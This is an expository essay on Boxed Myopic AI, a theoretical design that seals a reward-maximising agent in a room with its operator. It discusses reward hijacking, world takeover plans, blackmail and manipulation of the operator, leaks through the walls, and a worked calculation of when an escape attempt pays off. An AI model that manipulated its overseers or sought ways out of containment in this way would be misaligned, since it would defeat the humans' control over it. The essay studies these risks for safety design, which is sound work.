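# Boxed AI with the operator inside: whether a sealed room can keep information from leaving, and what the design must assume

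## The sealed room, the AI and the operator

Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI) is a theoretical design for a learning agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with the person who rewards it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) proposed it in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* as a way to get useful work from a very capable AI without giving it a reason to seek power in the outside world. The room has one door, and opening it ends the agent's current stretch of work.

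"Boxing" means keeping an AI behind physical and computational barriers so that any influence it has stays inside. The idea is older and broader than BoMAI, which locks the operator inside with the AI, whereas people are usually pictured outside the barriers.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation (some information about what happened) and a numerical reward. It learns to pick the actions that earn the most reward. The designer must assign rewards so that doing the task is the only good way to collect them. The approach is attractive because the same algorithm could learn to write a screenplay or plan a research programme, depending only on what earns the reward.

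Rewarding an agent for good answers works in practice when the agent is weak. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, argue that it fails when the agent is sufficiently capable. Their example is AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and plans for the highest expected reward. Suppose a person scores AIXI's answers by pressing keys. One of AIXI's hypotheses will be that its reward depends on which key is pressed on that computer, regardless of how good its answers are. The evidence will tend to favour this hypothesis because it is true. If there is a workable plan for taking control of the keyboard and keeping everyone else away from it for good, AIXI will collect more reward by carrying out that plan than by answering well. The plan would have to stop anyone who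 wanted the keyboard back, so it would become a plan for taking over the world.

Cohen and colleagues call this "reward hijacking", and they regard it as correct behaviour for a reward maximiser, not as a malfunction. They connect it to Stephen Omohundro's Instrumental Convergence Thesis, roughly the claim that an agent with a goal is likely to seek power, because power makes most goals easier to reach. One might suspect that better engineering would solve the problem. Victoria Krakovna has compiled a list of artificial systems that exploited flaws in their objectives, and a reader could go through it blaming a careless designer each time. The keyboard is harder to explain away like that. A designer can repair a badly written scoring rule, but any rule has to run on some physical machinery, and an agent with enough power can get at the machinery. (The argument does need the agent to be that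 capable, and it needs a takeover plan to exist.)

BoMAI is still a reward maximiser. What its designers changed is the horizon. They divide the agent's life into episodes of $m$ steps each, with a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and during episode $i$ the agent chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

$$r_{(i,0)} + r_{(i,1)} + \dots + r_{(i,m-1)}$$

and nothing else. Rewards in episode $i+1$ carry no weight until that episode starts. This is the sense in which the agent is "myopic". Its memory is not short, though: it keeps the record of all earlier episodes, learns from it, and does not assume that the world resets in between. Nor would a short horizon be enough by itself, since an agent with an internet connection might get hold of its own reward before the episode ran out. Hence the room.

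### Reader outside, reader inside

Two quite different arrangements go by the name of a box, and arguments about one do not carry over to the other automatically.

In the better-known arrangement, the AI sits inside, and a person outside reads its output on a screen and guards the exit. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses one such proposal, the Oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. According to its abstract, even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. According to *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, Bostrom suggested the name, and the paper's topics include physical security and "social engineering" by the oracle, meaning manipulation of the people who ask it questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already turned that danger into a role-play in *The AI-Box Experiment* (2002),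 in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another, who plays the gatekeeper, to open the box.

Someone who reads the AI's answers from outside the box is a weak point even if they never release the AI, because every answer they read has already left the box. They can act on an answer immediately, by sending an email or running code, while the AI is still working and collecting reward.

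BoMAI's operator reads the AI's text inside the sealed room and cannot act on it elsewhere until the door opens, by which time the rewards for that episode are final. Even an AI that completely won over the operator would still have to get information through the walls to affect anything outside during the episode. This is an advantage over a box with a guard outside, but the room now has to contain a person as well as a computer, and people move, make noise and give off heat.

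### One computer, one operator, one door

Each of BoMAI's actions is a text string of limited length, which appears on a screen. The operator reads it and enters a reply, also of limited length, along with a numerical reward. They are not meant to communicate in any other way. The computer has no connection to the outside and runs a formally verified operating system, meaning that there is a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification.

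To leave, the operator presses a button. Before the door opens, the computer completes the episode by giving the agent a reward of 0 and an empty string as its observation for each remaining step. If the operator presses the button after step 60 of a 100-step episode, the agent receives no reward for the last 40 steps and can have collected at most 60 in total. A time limit ends the episode even if nobody presses the button. Once the episode ends, BoMAI takes no action until an operator starts the next one, at which point the door locks again.

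Information leaves the room between episodes, in the operator's memory. The design would be useless otherwise. Michael Cohen described one way to use it in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), his forum post introducing the design. An eminent cancer researcher goes in, asks for a research proposal, and comes out to test it. The proposal may sound plausible and still be worthless. If so, the researcher goes back in having learned something from the failure and can judge the next proposal slightly better.

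The rule about the door also restricts which questions are worth asking. Wei Dai, a commenter, gave the example of a patient who lists some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes and the agent says so, the operator will hurry out and the agent will get 0 for the rest of the episode, so it gets more reward by answering no. Cohen accepted the point. The task has to be one that the operator can reward without leaving, so "give an answer that sounds plausible to the operator" qualifies, but "give the true answer to this hard question" does not.

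Cohen and colleagues sketch a room enclosed in nested layers of glass, near-vacuum and concrete, which they consider elaborate but within the budget of a nation or a large company.

### Operator and mentor

The operator is in the room because some work needs a human judge. Supervising the AI is not the purpose, and Cohen and colleagues say explicitly that "Having a human in the loop is not a safety measure". For a simple task, an automatic scorer could replace the operator. In the forum discussion, Cohen gives the example of a system that reads the AI's text as an amino acid sequence, synthesises the protein, measures how it behaves and sets the reward accordingly. Nobody knows how to write such a scorer for a good argument or a promising research agenda, but with a person in the room BoMAI can attempt those tasks too.

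The safety argument therefore cannot depend on the operator's judgment. An operator who is gullible, or even devoted to the AI, will make the answers unreliable, because the agent has an incentive to be convincing and is correct only insofar as the operator can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones. The room must prevent even such an operator from getting a message out while the door is shut.

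The design involves another person besides the operator, called the mentor. An agent that always does what currently looks best may never find out that something else was better, so reinforcement learners also need to explore. BoMAI explores for whole episodes at a time, during which the mentor chooses actions in place of the AI, while the operator still reads the text, replies and enters the rewards.

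Wei Dai also asked why the agent shouldn't explore for itself. Cohen replied that the smarter automatic exploration methods he had considered were unsafe because they were insatiably curious: "the agent has to try killing everyone just to check" that doing so is not a cheat code, which a human mentor will not try.

BoMAI calls on the mentor more often when it has more to learn. The probability that a given episode is exploratory is

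$$p_{exp} = \min\{1, \eta \cdot \mathrm{IG}\}$$

where IG is the amount of information the agent expects to gain from an episode under the mentor's control, about the world and about how the mentor behaves, and $\eta$ is a constant that the designer sets. As the agent learns, IG shrinks and the mentor has less to do. Cohen and colleagues prove, on the assumption that the agent starts out giving some credence to the truth, that BoMAI eventually collects reward at least as well as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, though they offer this as speculation. They also point out that once the users are satisfied with the agent's performance they can dismiss the mentor, at the price of any guarantee of further improvement.

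### From forum post to journal article

There are several versions of BoMAI, and some well-known objections apply only to the early ones.

Cohen began with a kind of oracle whose "true answers" would be those that helped a person make accurate predictions. While working out what this required, he arrived at the box, noticed that the same setup would suit an ordinary reinforcement learner, and simplified the design. He posted the result to the Alignment Forum in early 2019, before he was comfortable with anyone citing it, and offered cash prizes for good comments. The post claimed that the agent would become "benign" in the limit, given four assumptions. Wei Dai won one of the prizes for objecting to that word, because a "benign" agent would still hack the operator's mind for maximum reward if it could. Cohen agreed that there was no guarantee about what happens to the operator. The exchange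 led to the replacement term "unambitious", which means only that the agent has no incentive to shape the world outside the room.

In a revised version, posted to the preprint server arXiv by 30 May 2019, the operator left through an antechamber and, with some fixed probability, had to take a drug causing retrograde amnesia. The drug was meant to steer the agent away from certain mistaken beliefs about how the outside world affects its reward, not to stop leaks. The mentor, then called the "explorer", was also in a sealed room and could leave only when the operator did.

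Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) published the conference version of *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* at AAAI, a major AI conference, in proceedings dated 3 April 2020. They had dropped the amnesia and instead shaped the agent's beliefs by penalising hypotheses that need a lot of memory to compute what happens during an episode. This change replaced two of the old assumptions with a new one.

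The 2021 journal version, in the *IEEE Journal on Selected Areas in Information Theory*, keeps the room and adds two variants. One puts two AIs in the box to argue opposite sides of a yes-or-no question in front of the operator, and both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. The other returns to Cohen's original oracle and scores the agent by how well the operator can forecast events after reading its text.

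No version could be run in practice, and Cohen and colleagues themselves call BoMAI "not remotely tractable". The agent has to consider an enormous class of hypotheses to be sure of including the true one, which means simulating the entire world and many alternatives to it. Planning also takes too much computation because, as one commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* observed, the algorithm searches a space of action sequences that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Cohen replied that a practical system would use an approximate search, and that someone would then have to check whether the approximation broke the safety result. Cohen and colleagues compare BoMAI to minimax, an exhaustive game-playing procedure that is impractical for chess or Go as it stands but without which, they say, nobody could have conceived of AlphaZero.

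The room does not depend on the algorithm, so a builder could in principle put a different AI inside it. But the whole design relies on one claim in the description of the setup, that information cannot leave as long as the door is closed. Information can leave a room by routes other than the door, so this claim holds only if those routes are closed too.

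## Why a closed door would remove the reason to reach outside

Suppose the room works, so that nothing inside it can affect the outside world while the door is shut. Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent then has nothing to gain from the outside world. BoMAI picks its actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and leaving ends the episode. By then the computer has already given out every reward for the episode, so changing the outside world cannot raise the total that the agent is maximising.

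Cohen and colleagues call an act "instrumentally useful" if it could help an agent attain its goal, and nothing BoMAI might do to the outside world is useful in this sense. The argument doesn't require the agent to be weak or ignorant. It might know exactly how to take over a government and would still have no reason to, because it would gain that power only after the last reward that counts. It may well seek power inside the room, for instance over the operator, and the argument doesn't rule this out.

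The four steps depend heavily on the agent's myopia. A far-sighted agent in the same perfect room would have plenty of reason to reach outside. It could spend its first episode persuading the operator to leave and hire someone to rewire the computer, so that each of the next thousand episodes gave the maximum reward. The walls would not prevent this, since the operator is allowed to leave. BoMAI has no reason to pursue this plan because it gives those later episodes no weight.

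In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, one commenter asked whether the agent might still come to care about other episodes. The agent in episode 117 might notice that it is in the same position as the agent in episodes 116 and 118, and trade rewards with them "acausally". In such a trade, each party favours the others without communicating, because it expects parties that reason alike to do the same. Cohen answered that BoMAI would not make this trade because it is a causal decision theorist, which judges an action only by its effects. The commenter then worried that such an agent might have a reason to create a successor that reasons differently. Someone else pointed out that BoMAI could only do so by sending text to the operator, who cannot build a new AI without leaving the room and ending the episode.

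### An episode cut short after step 4

Take an episode of 10 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step. The operator gives 0.9 at each of the first four steps and then presses the button. The computer fills in six zeros before the door opens, so the agent's total is

$$4 \times 0.9 + 6 \times 0 = 3.6$$

If the operator had stayed and kept scoring at the same rate, the total would have been 9. If the operator instead left because the agent had talked them into some enormous project outside, and the project succeeded completely a week later, the total for the episode would still be 3.6. The agent would have given up 5.4 points for a project that cannot add to its total.

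The order of events matters. If the door opened before the last six steps ran, a grateful ally could walk in and enter a reward of 1 for each step. The total would be 9.6, so a plan that went through the outside world would earn more than one that stayed inside the room.

Any value that the designer fixes in advance, not just 0, would put the remaining rewards beyond the reach of outside events. But filling in 1s would give the agent a reason to get rid of the operator immediately, because it would earn the full 10 with the room empty. Filling in 0s gives it a reason to keep the operator in the room, which is why it would tell the patient in Wei Dai's example that they need no emergency treatment. Wei Dai suggested letting the operator enter one total reward for the whole episode, at any time, so that the agent would gain nothing by prolonging the episode. Cohen agreed that this was possible,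 with the episode ending once the reward was entered.

Cohen and colleagues also expect the agent to learn from the zeros, early on, that reward stops when the door opens prematurely, and they note that episodes led by the mentor could reinforce this. They think the agent would learn it well before it knew enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. This is an informal argument, which they themselves call "hand-waving".

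### The path missing from the diagram

Cohen and colleagues also present the argument as a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one item to another means that the first directly influences the second. Once an item's direct causes are known, only its effects can provide further information about it. The diagram covers the agent's actions, the observations and rewards it receives, and the states of the room and the outside world. Bold type marks the rewards the agent is maximising in the current episode.

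During an episode, the agent's text changes the state of the room, mostly by changing what the operator thinks, and the state of the room determines the next observation and reward. Between episodes the operator can leave and come back, so the room and the outside world can influence each other. An action in episode 5 can therefore have effects along this path:

action in episode 5 → room → outside world → room in episode 6 → rewards in episode 6

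The design needs this path. It is how a research proposal gets out to be tested and how the operator comes back better informed. The diagram has no path of the following kind:

action in episode 5 → room → outside world → rewards in episode 5

Removing the incentive requires both the closed room and myopia. The closed room prevents the agent from affecting the current episode's rewards through the outside world, and myopia means the agent doesn't value later rewards. As a result, Cohen and colleagues write, there is no "actionable intervention incentive" on the state of the outside world. They take the term from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who developed this kind of diagram for studying incentives.

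The outside world still affects the agent's reward, because what the operator learned last week shapes how they score answers today. The agent can work out that this world exists, since something must explain why the operator comes back knowing more than before. But it can't change that world in time to affect a reward it cares about.

A causal diagram describes how a correctly built room would work, but the agent acts on its own beliefs, which might be wrong. Rewards that are "set in stone" when the door opens are actually stored in silicon, which Cohen and colleagues call "a famously mutable substrate". An agent that believed its reward was whatever number the computer ended up storing might see a reason to have someone tamper with the memory later, so the designers have to shape its beliefs as well as its surroundings.

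### Out of the room and back

The agent has an incentive to affect the outside world only if something can get out of the room and its consequences can change the agent's reward before the episode ends.

In the debate variant, each AI earns reward if the human judge decides in its favour. Cohen observed in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that, without a box, either debater has an incentive to get the judge to create another AI that takes over the world, replaces the judge and decides the debate in that debater's favour. The debater would thus act on the outside world in order to win the debate. In the sealed room, this plan fails because both debaters lose as soon as the judge leaves to build the other AI.

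The same analysis applies to a leak. Suppose that at step 3 of a 10-step episode, the agent gets a signal through the wall to someone willing to help. To benefit the agent, that person has to change one of the remaining rewards. Opening the door would set them all to 0, so the helper must either alter the computer through the wall or get a message in to the operator. If neither is possible, the leak only goes outwards and the agent has no motive to use it.

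The agent can still cause harm outside the room even if nothing comes back in, because the operator can carry its ideas out when leaving. Wei Dai worried that the agent might win high rewards by persuading the operator of a worldview that the operator would later want to spread. The agent would be rewarded for the operator's enthusiasm inside the room, and any effect on other people would be a by-product.

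Cohen granted that nobody can rule out side effects of what happens in the box, since "these side effects are the only reason it's useful". He argued that an outcome as surprising as extinction is unlikely unless something is optimising for it. He compared the situation to the first nuclear reaction, when people were right to wonder whether the atmosphere would ignite. Wei Dai replied that he meant, more specifically, bad but extremely persuasive ideas that permanently limit what humanity can achieve. By Cohen's account, both thought a superintelligence that set out to spread such an idea would probably succeed. They disagreed about how likely such an idea was to spread by accident.

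Cohen is surely right that an accident is less likely than a deliberate attempt. But the by-product here is somewhat related to what the agent is optimising, because an idea that can persuade one intelligent adult in an afternoon probably has some of the properties that would help it persuade others.

An unambitious agent also has no reason to be careful. When several actions have the same expected reward, BoMAI's algorithm picks between them arbitrarily. If one of two equally rewarding answers would lead the operator to do something disastrous the following week, nothing in the agent's objective favours the other.

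Blackmail looks like an exception to the round-trip rule. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. If the operator is afraid enough to comply, the agent is rewarded in the same episode, without anything having left the room. Cohen and colleagues consider this more serious than a wrong answer, but not extremely dangerous. The agent can act outside only through the operator, "knowingly or unknowingly", after they leave. The operator could therefore defeat the threat by doing nothing in the outside world, which makes it hard for the agent to threaten credibly. This argument is convincing if the threat depends on the operator's cooperation, but less so if the operator might carry out the harmful act without recognising it, because they wouldn't know what to avoid and would have to do nothing at all.

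### How tight the seal has to be

The argument so far assumes that the agent has no chance of completing the round trip. A real room might leave it a small chance, and whether that tempts the agent depends on what it gives up by trying.

Here is an example with invented numbers, which do not come from Cohen and colleagues. An episode has 100 steps, so the most the agent can earn is 100. An "escape attempt" means trying to affect the outside world in a way that comes back as reward before the episode ends. It yields 100 if it succeeds. If it fails, it yields 40, perhaps because the operator notices and opens the door early. With a probability of success $p$, the expected reward from trying is

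$$100p + 40(1-p) = 40 + 60p$$

If staying put yields 98, an attempt to reach outside is better only when $40 + 60p > 98$, or when its chance of success is above about 97%. If a stricter operator makes staying put worth only 50, an attempt is worth making whenever that chance is above about 17%. A leak that works 30% of the time would therefore not be worth trying under the generous operator but would be under the strict one, even though the walls are the same.

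In general, if staying put earns $S$, success earns $W$ and failure earns $F$, with $W$ greater than $F$, the break-even chance is

$$p^* = \frac{S-F}{W-F}$$

The next table gives the break-even chance for the original failure payoff of 40 and for a harsher one of 0, with success always worth 100.

| Reward for staying put | Break-even chance if failure earns 40 | Break-even chance if failure earns 0 |
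|---|---|---|
| 98 | 97% | 98% |
| 70 | 50% | 70% |
| 50 | 17% | 50% |
| 40 | 0% | 40% |

Increasing the loss from failure helps most when the operator is strict. It triples the break-even chance in the row for 50 but hardly changes the top row.

A failed attempt could also leave the agent no worse off. Suppose two wordings of an answer would please the operator equally, and one of them has a tiny chance of setting off some useful process outside. The agent then gets the same reward for failing as for staying put, so $F = S$ and the break-even chance is zero. Any chance of success, however small, is worth taking if success would bring more reward than staying put. A nearly perfect seal isn't good enough against attempts like this, unless the agent already expects the maximum reward.

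A commenter under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* made a similar point without the numbers. Cohen had suggested making the operator harder to manipulate by adding a monitor to watch the operator and set the episode's rewards to 0 if anything looked suspicious. The commenter replied that "wireheading acts as a safety valve". Wireheading means getting reward by interfering with its source instead of doing the task, which in this room would mean manipulating the operator. As long as manipulation is an easy way to get full reward, the agent won't try anything harder. If manipulation becomes hard, another route may become easiest, such as using the computer's circuitry to push atoms around. On this view, the most dangerous operator is one who is determined not to give full reward and is hard to manipulate.

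By the break-even formula, the commenter is right about the direction of the effect, but strictness is dangerous only when it lowers the reward the agent can expect from staying in the room. If the agent can produce good answers, a demanding operator who gives them nearly full reward creates little temptation to leave. The temptation grows when the agent can't meet the standard, which is most likely on the hard problems that would justify building such a room.

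Giving the agent high rewards also has limits as a safety measure. If the operator gives every answer 98, the agent cannot learn which answers are good. Even then, an agent that expects 99.98 from staying put would prefer a plan worth 99.99, as the commenter acknowledged. Cohen did not think that a commitment to high rewards would save anyone. The commenter also said that they would not trust a door with a kill switch to hold a superintelligent AI, and Cohen replied that if this was right, the setup was not safe.

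### Wanting to leave and being able to leave

A critic in the same discussion argued that either the AI doesn't want to get out of the box, in which case the box need not be secure, or it can't get out, in which case the AI need not be safe (and probably won't be very useful). The critic thought BoMAI wouldn't want to leave as long as manipulating the operator was easier than escaping, and concluded that the box didn't have to be perfect.

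Cohen's reply to the safety-valve argument also answers the dilemma. He wrote that the safety benefit comes from the agent's lack of goals in the outside world, "which it lacks if and only if the box is secure".

BoMAI values an action for the reward it can bring within the episode, so a plan to leave that cannot work is worth nothing to it. In the dilemma, wanting to leave and being able to leave are separate matters, as they often are for a person, since a prisoner can long for freedom even when escape is impossible. But BoMAI has no motive to leave *because* it can't gain anything by leaving, so it would be a mistake to treat the missing motive as a reason to be less careful about sealing the room.

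An AI's aims matter even if the room is flawless, because the room is sealed only during an episode. Afterwards the operator leaves with whatever the AI has told them, which is also why a sealed AI can be useful. An AI that cared about the distant future could choose its words for their effect after the door opened.

The critic has a point when the room is good but imperfect, because Cohen's "if and only if" is then too strong. A leak that can't bring anything back into the reward gives the agent no motive to use it. Neither does a leak with a 30% chance of success, if staying put earns 98 and a failed attempt would lower the agent's reward. In such cases the agent stays put even though the box is not secure. But a builder who relied on this would be assuming that the operator is easy to please or manipulate, and that every failed attempt lowers the agent's reward.

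A flaw in the walls could also remove the agent's indifference to the outside world, so the two are not independent safeguards. Suppose the builders overlook a way for the agent to affect the outside world and benefit from doing so before the episode ends. Once the agent learns of it, the walls no longer contain the agent, and it may no longer be indifferent to what happens outside.

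## Which premises are required, assumed or proved

Cohen and colleagues write in their description of the setup that "as long as the door is closed, information cannot leave the room." This reads like a plain fact about the room, such as how many doors it has.

A commenter in the forum discussion suggested making clear that the door being the only way out for information "isn't an assumption but a requirement of the setup". To meet that requirement, someone has to find every other way information could leave and rule it out, supposing that the AI has already compromised the operator.

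That last condition changes what counts as a sealed room. Suppose the operator has a working phone in their pocket. The room would pass any trial run with an operator loyal to the builders, who would leave the phone there, but an operator who had come to serve the AI would use it to send a message. The room meets the requirement only if the operator has no phone or the phone can't get a signal out.

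A requirement is a property that the builders must give the room. They can check for it and fix any gaps they find. An assumption is an unproven claim about the world, which the builders can't make true. If physics allows a kind of signal that nobody has discovered, for example, careful building won't change that, and people can only gather evidence about whether such a signal exists. A theorem is a conditional statement, so it remains true even if the room is built badly, but it applies to a real room only if the builders have met the requirements and the assumptions are true.

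Someone who doubts an assumption is normally expected to give a reason, but the builders have to show that a requirement is met. If no critic has thought of a leak, that is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

Meeting a requirement can depend on assumptions. In the journal version, Cohen and colleagues treat the disputed sentence as a specification and refer to a design for a room that is "opaque to all known ways that information can traverse space". Engineers can check a room against the known ways, but they have to assume there are no others. The design also aims for slightly less than the sentence promises. Cohen and colleagues argue that it can stop the operator from communicating more than "X bits" to the outside during an episode, where the designer chooses the threshold X. Their causal diagram has no arrow from the room to the outside world during an episode, but a room built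 to this design might let a very small amount of information out.

### How a leak undermines the proof

Builders can't use the Eventual Benignity theorem to justify tolerating a leak, because a leak can give the agent a reason to care about the outside world. The theorem is that the agent eventually plans with a benign world-model, one in which an episode's rewards don't depend on outside events caused by that episode's actions. A leak would break the formal argument at an assumption called Space Requirements, which is roughly that any accurate world-model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.

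Suppose the room has a leak that lets the agent affect its own reward through the outside world before the episode ends. The true world-model has to include this leak, so it isn't benign. It is also perfectly accurate, and it can't use more memory than itself, so the Space Requirements assumption is false and the theorem no longer applies. Cohen and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from their definitions.

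So a builder can't assess the Space Requirements assumption separately from the walls, because it might be very reasonable for a sealed room but wrong for one with a bad seal.

### The status of each premise

The table lists the premises of the design along with the two conclusions that people are most likely to want from it.

| Premise or conclusion | Status | What would support it | What would defeat it |
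|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed room | Requirement | A design that closes every route, and tests in which the person inside tries to signal | One route that the builders left open |
| Untampered computer | Assumption in the paper, requirement for a builder | Hardware out of the operator's reach, and a guard on it between episodes | Anyone altering the program or the stored rewards |
| Formally verified, disconnected operating system | Requirement | A checked proof and an inspection of every connection | A network link, or hardware behaviour outside the proof |
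| Physical assumptions of the box design | Assumption | Established physics and knowledge of the human body | A kind of signal, or a bodily ability, that they exclude |
| Episodic reward maximisation | True of BoMAI by definition, requirement for a real machine | Checking that the program plans only for the current episode | An approximation that pursues something else |
| Prior Support | Assumption | A very broad class of hypotheses, and evidence that a computer could simulate the world | A world, or a mentor, that no hypothesis in the class matches |
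| Space Requirements | Assumption | Experiments on how much memory accurate models need, or a derivation from simpler assumptions | An accurate, non-benign world-model that needs no more memory than the truth |
| Eventual benignity | Theorem | The published proof | An error in the proof or, for a real machine, a false premise |
| Safe behaviour before the limit | Informal argument | A proof covering the agent's whole lifetime | A harmful plan made while the agent is still learning |

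Some of these premises are harder to classify than the table suggests. Cohen and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the computer, "like all results in computer science". The comparison is fair for the mathematics, but a reward maximiser, unlike a sorting program, might benefit from having someone alter its hardware. If someone changed a stored reward even once, BoMAI would also have evidence for the dangerous hypothesis that its reward is whatever the computer ends up storing. The paper's design puts the computer inside a wall, where the operator can't reach it during an episode, but the doors are open between episodes, so a builder would need to protect the computer then too.

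BoMAI maximises reward within each episode by definition, so this premise needs no evidence. But any version that could be run would have to approximate BoMAI's planning. In the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen wrote that if an approximation did break the safety result, the most plausible cause would be "optimization daemons", parts of a system that come to pursue goals of their own.

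Prior Support requires the agent to give some initial credence both to the true environment and to the mentor's actual way of choosing actions. The designer chooses which hypotheses the agent considers, but whether they include the true ones also depends on what the world is like. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a class containing every computable function would be enough for each. They introduce the assumption for their results about intelligence, but the safety proof also needs it, because that proof relies on the agent's predictions becoming accurate.

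A commenter under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* asked whether quantum mechanics was a problem, since an ordinary computer may need exponentially more time to simulate a quantum system. Cohen answered that this did not threaten Prior Support, because even an enormous amount of computation per episode is bounded. The commenter replied that because the agent at that stage penalised slow hypotheses, it would give the true one so little initial credence that it might never see enough evidence to adopt it. Cohen agreed that this was bad in practice, though it did not affect the theorems.

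### The evidence for Space Requirements

Cohen and colleagues tried to test a simplified form of Space Requirements by asking whether modeling a larger environment takes more memory. They used results from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for learning agents. For each of ten tasks, they picked the agent with the smallest neural network from those that scored above the median. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and the size of the environment by the number of variables needed to describe its state.

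The widths tend to increase with the size of the environment. Balancing a pendulum, a task with 3 variables, took a width of 8, while the hardest walking task, with 24 variables, took 1,600. But an easier version of the walking task, also with 24 variables, took only 400, so much of the increase may come from difficulty rather than size.

Another problem is that several of the agents use methods such as deep Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring without building a model of the environment. The width of such a network shows how much memory it took to act well, which differs from the memory needed to predict what happens next. Cohen and colleagues say they "certainly do not claim to settle the matter". They would prefer to compare pairs of environments in which one contains everything in the other and more, as the world contains the room, but they found no existing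 data of that kind.

### From four assumptions to two

The original forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, announced a result "given four assumptions", but the published paper has only two numbered assumptions. Cohen and colleagues named all four in their May 2019 revision. By then they had renamed one and slightly strengthened another.

| Assumption in May 2019 | Roughly what it means | In the published paper |
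|---|---|---|
| Prior Support | The truth is among the agent's hypotheses | Kept |
| Useless Computation | A world-model that looks beyond the episode to find the reward wastes computing time when it wrongly guesses whether the operator will take the amnesia drug | Dropped, along with the drug |
| No Grue (originally Natural Prior) | A world-model that switches between different rules gets less initial credence than one that sticks to a single rule | Dropped |
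| Real-World Simulation | The only short English description of a world-model that fits the agent's experience is that it simulates something in the real world | Dropped |

"Grue" is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are green until some future date and blue from then on. All the evidence that grass is green fits equally well with the hypothesis that grass is grue. The No Grue assumption gives BoMAI a reason to prefer the green hypothesis.

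In an update to the post, Cohen said that Useless Computation and No Grue had become obsolete and that the argument now depended on Space Requirements. Dropping two of the four original assumptions and adding one leaves three, but he didn't mention Real-World Simulation, so it is unclear whether the argument still depends on it.

It and No Grue were meant to handle world-models that fit the agent's experience but match nothing recognisable in the world. In the published version, the definition of "benign" handles them. A world-model is benign only if its rewards match some real-world quantity that the agent can't influence through the outside world. One that matches nothing recognisable is therefore non-benign, and Space Requirements covers it along with the other non-benign world-models.

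Reducing the assumptions from four to two doesn't halve what the reader has to accept, because Space Requirements replaces three of them with a claim about every accurate world-model that isn't benign, including ones too strange for anyone to have thought of. It is still an improvement in one respect, since "uses more memory" has a precise meaning, unlike "a short English sentence". Cohen and colleagues had called the three earlier safety assumptions "very plausible but not ironclad".

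The conclusion also changed. In May 2019, it was that the agent would become benign with probability 1 if the penalty on slow hypotheses was strong enough. In the published theorem, the penalty is on memory, and the probability approaches 1 as the penalty gets stronger, so any particular penalty can leave some chance that the agent never settles on benign world-models.

### Safety before the limit

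"Eventually" in the theorem means after some finite number of episodes, and the theorem puts no upper limit on that number. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, showed how much this could matter in a comment on the first version, whose agent penalised slow hypotheses. Suppose that simulating one episode of the real world takes $10^{15}$ steps of computation, and that each step multiplies a hypothesis's initial weight by 0.999. The true hypothesis is then penalised by a factor of

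$$0.999^{10^{15}} \approx e^{-10^{12}}$$

A rival hypothesis could avoid nearly all of this by including a table of precomputed answers for the first $N$ episodes. The first version didn't count the time needed to prepare the table, so the rival was only slightly more complicated than the truth. Christiano estimated that the speed penalty, which was supposed to weed out dangerous hypotheses, would have no effect until $N$ exceeded the busy beaver number for $10^{12}$, which is more episodes than any real agent would last. That number is roughly the longest that a program of that size can run before stopping.

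Cohen conceded the point and changed how the agent weighs its hypotheses. The published version uses a different penalty, so Christiano's calculation doesn't apply to it. The theorem for the first version may still have been correct, but it would have given the builders no guarantee about any episode in their lifetimes.

Christiano also noticed an unnumbered premise, that "nothing goes irreversibly wrong at any finite time". The theorem is about an endless series of episodes, all run as intended, but if the agent caused a catastrophe in episode 50, there might be no later episodes.

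A guarantee that an agent will eventually behave well does not rule out dangerous behavior before then, as another exchange under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* shows. A commenter argued that an agent with a false belief about its memory could act on it only finitely many times, because each attempt would produce evidence against the belief. After the last attempt it would behave well forever, so the theorem would be true without any special machinery. Cohen replied that he had deliberately looked for a setup whose result "followed from reasons that don't require dangerous behavior in the interim". His reply gives more reason for confidence than the theorem alone, but it concerns how the proof works rather than what the theorem guarantees, and the commenter doubted that the machinery was enough to secure the stronger result of safety in the interim.

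Cohen considered letting the mentor control a fixed number of episodes at the start. He thought that if the number was large enough, the agent would be benign when it first took over, but that there might then be a period in which it wasn't. During that period it would be dangerous only if it was mistaken about the world, "like a self-driving car". He couldn't think of a dangerous world-model that was likely to be the one the agent ranked highest then. He didn't put much weight on his failure to think of one, because it had taken him months to notice the dangerous hypothesis about stored rewards.

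In the published paper, Cohen and colleagues offer "only informal claims" about this period. They expect the agent to learn early on that an open door means no more reward. They also argue that eventual unambitiousness "doesn't happen by accident", and that whatever produces it is probably at work throughout the agent's life. The second argument seems plausible for the penalty on memory, which applies from the first episode. It is less reassuring about the agent's accuracy, which the proof also requires, because the agent has to become accurate through experience.

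## How the agent is led to ignore the outside world

Sealing the room is not enough, because BoMAI acts on its world-model, the hypothesis it uses to predict which observations and rewards will follow its actions. If that world-model wrongly implies that outside events can raise the current episode's reward, the agent will try to bring those events about.

At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the world-model that is most probable given everything it has seen, and plans using only that one. A dangerous world-model therefore affects the plan only if it is ranked first.

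A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* wondered whether it might be enough for the agent to believe that the box works, even if the box leaks. BoMAI's design doesn't allow for this, because the agent is meant to become accurate, and a builder who left a leak would be hoping that the agent never found evidence of it.

### Two hypotheses that fit the same data

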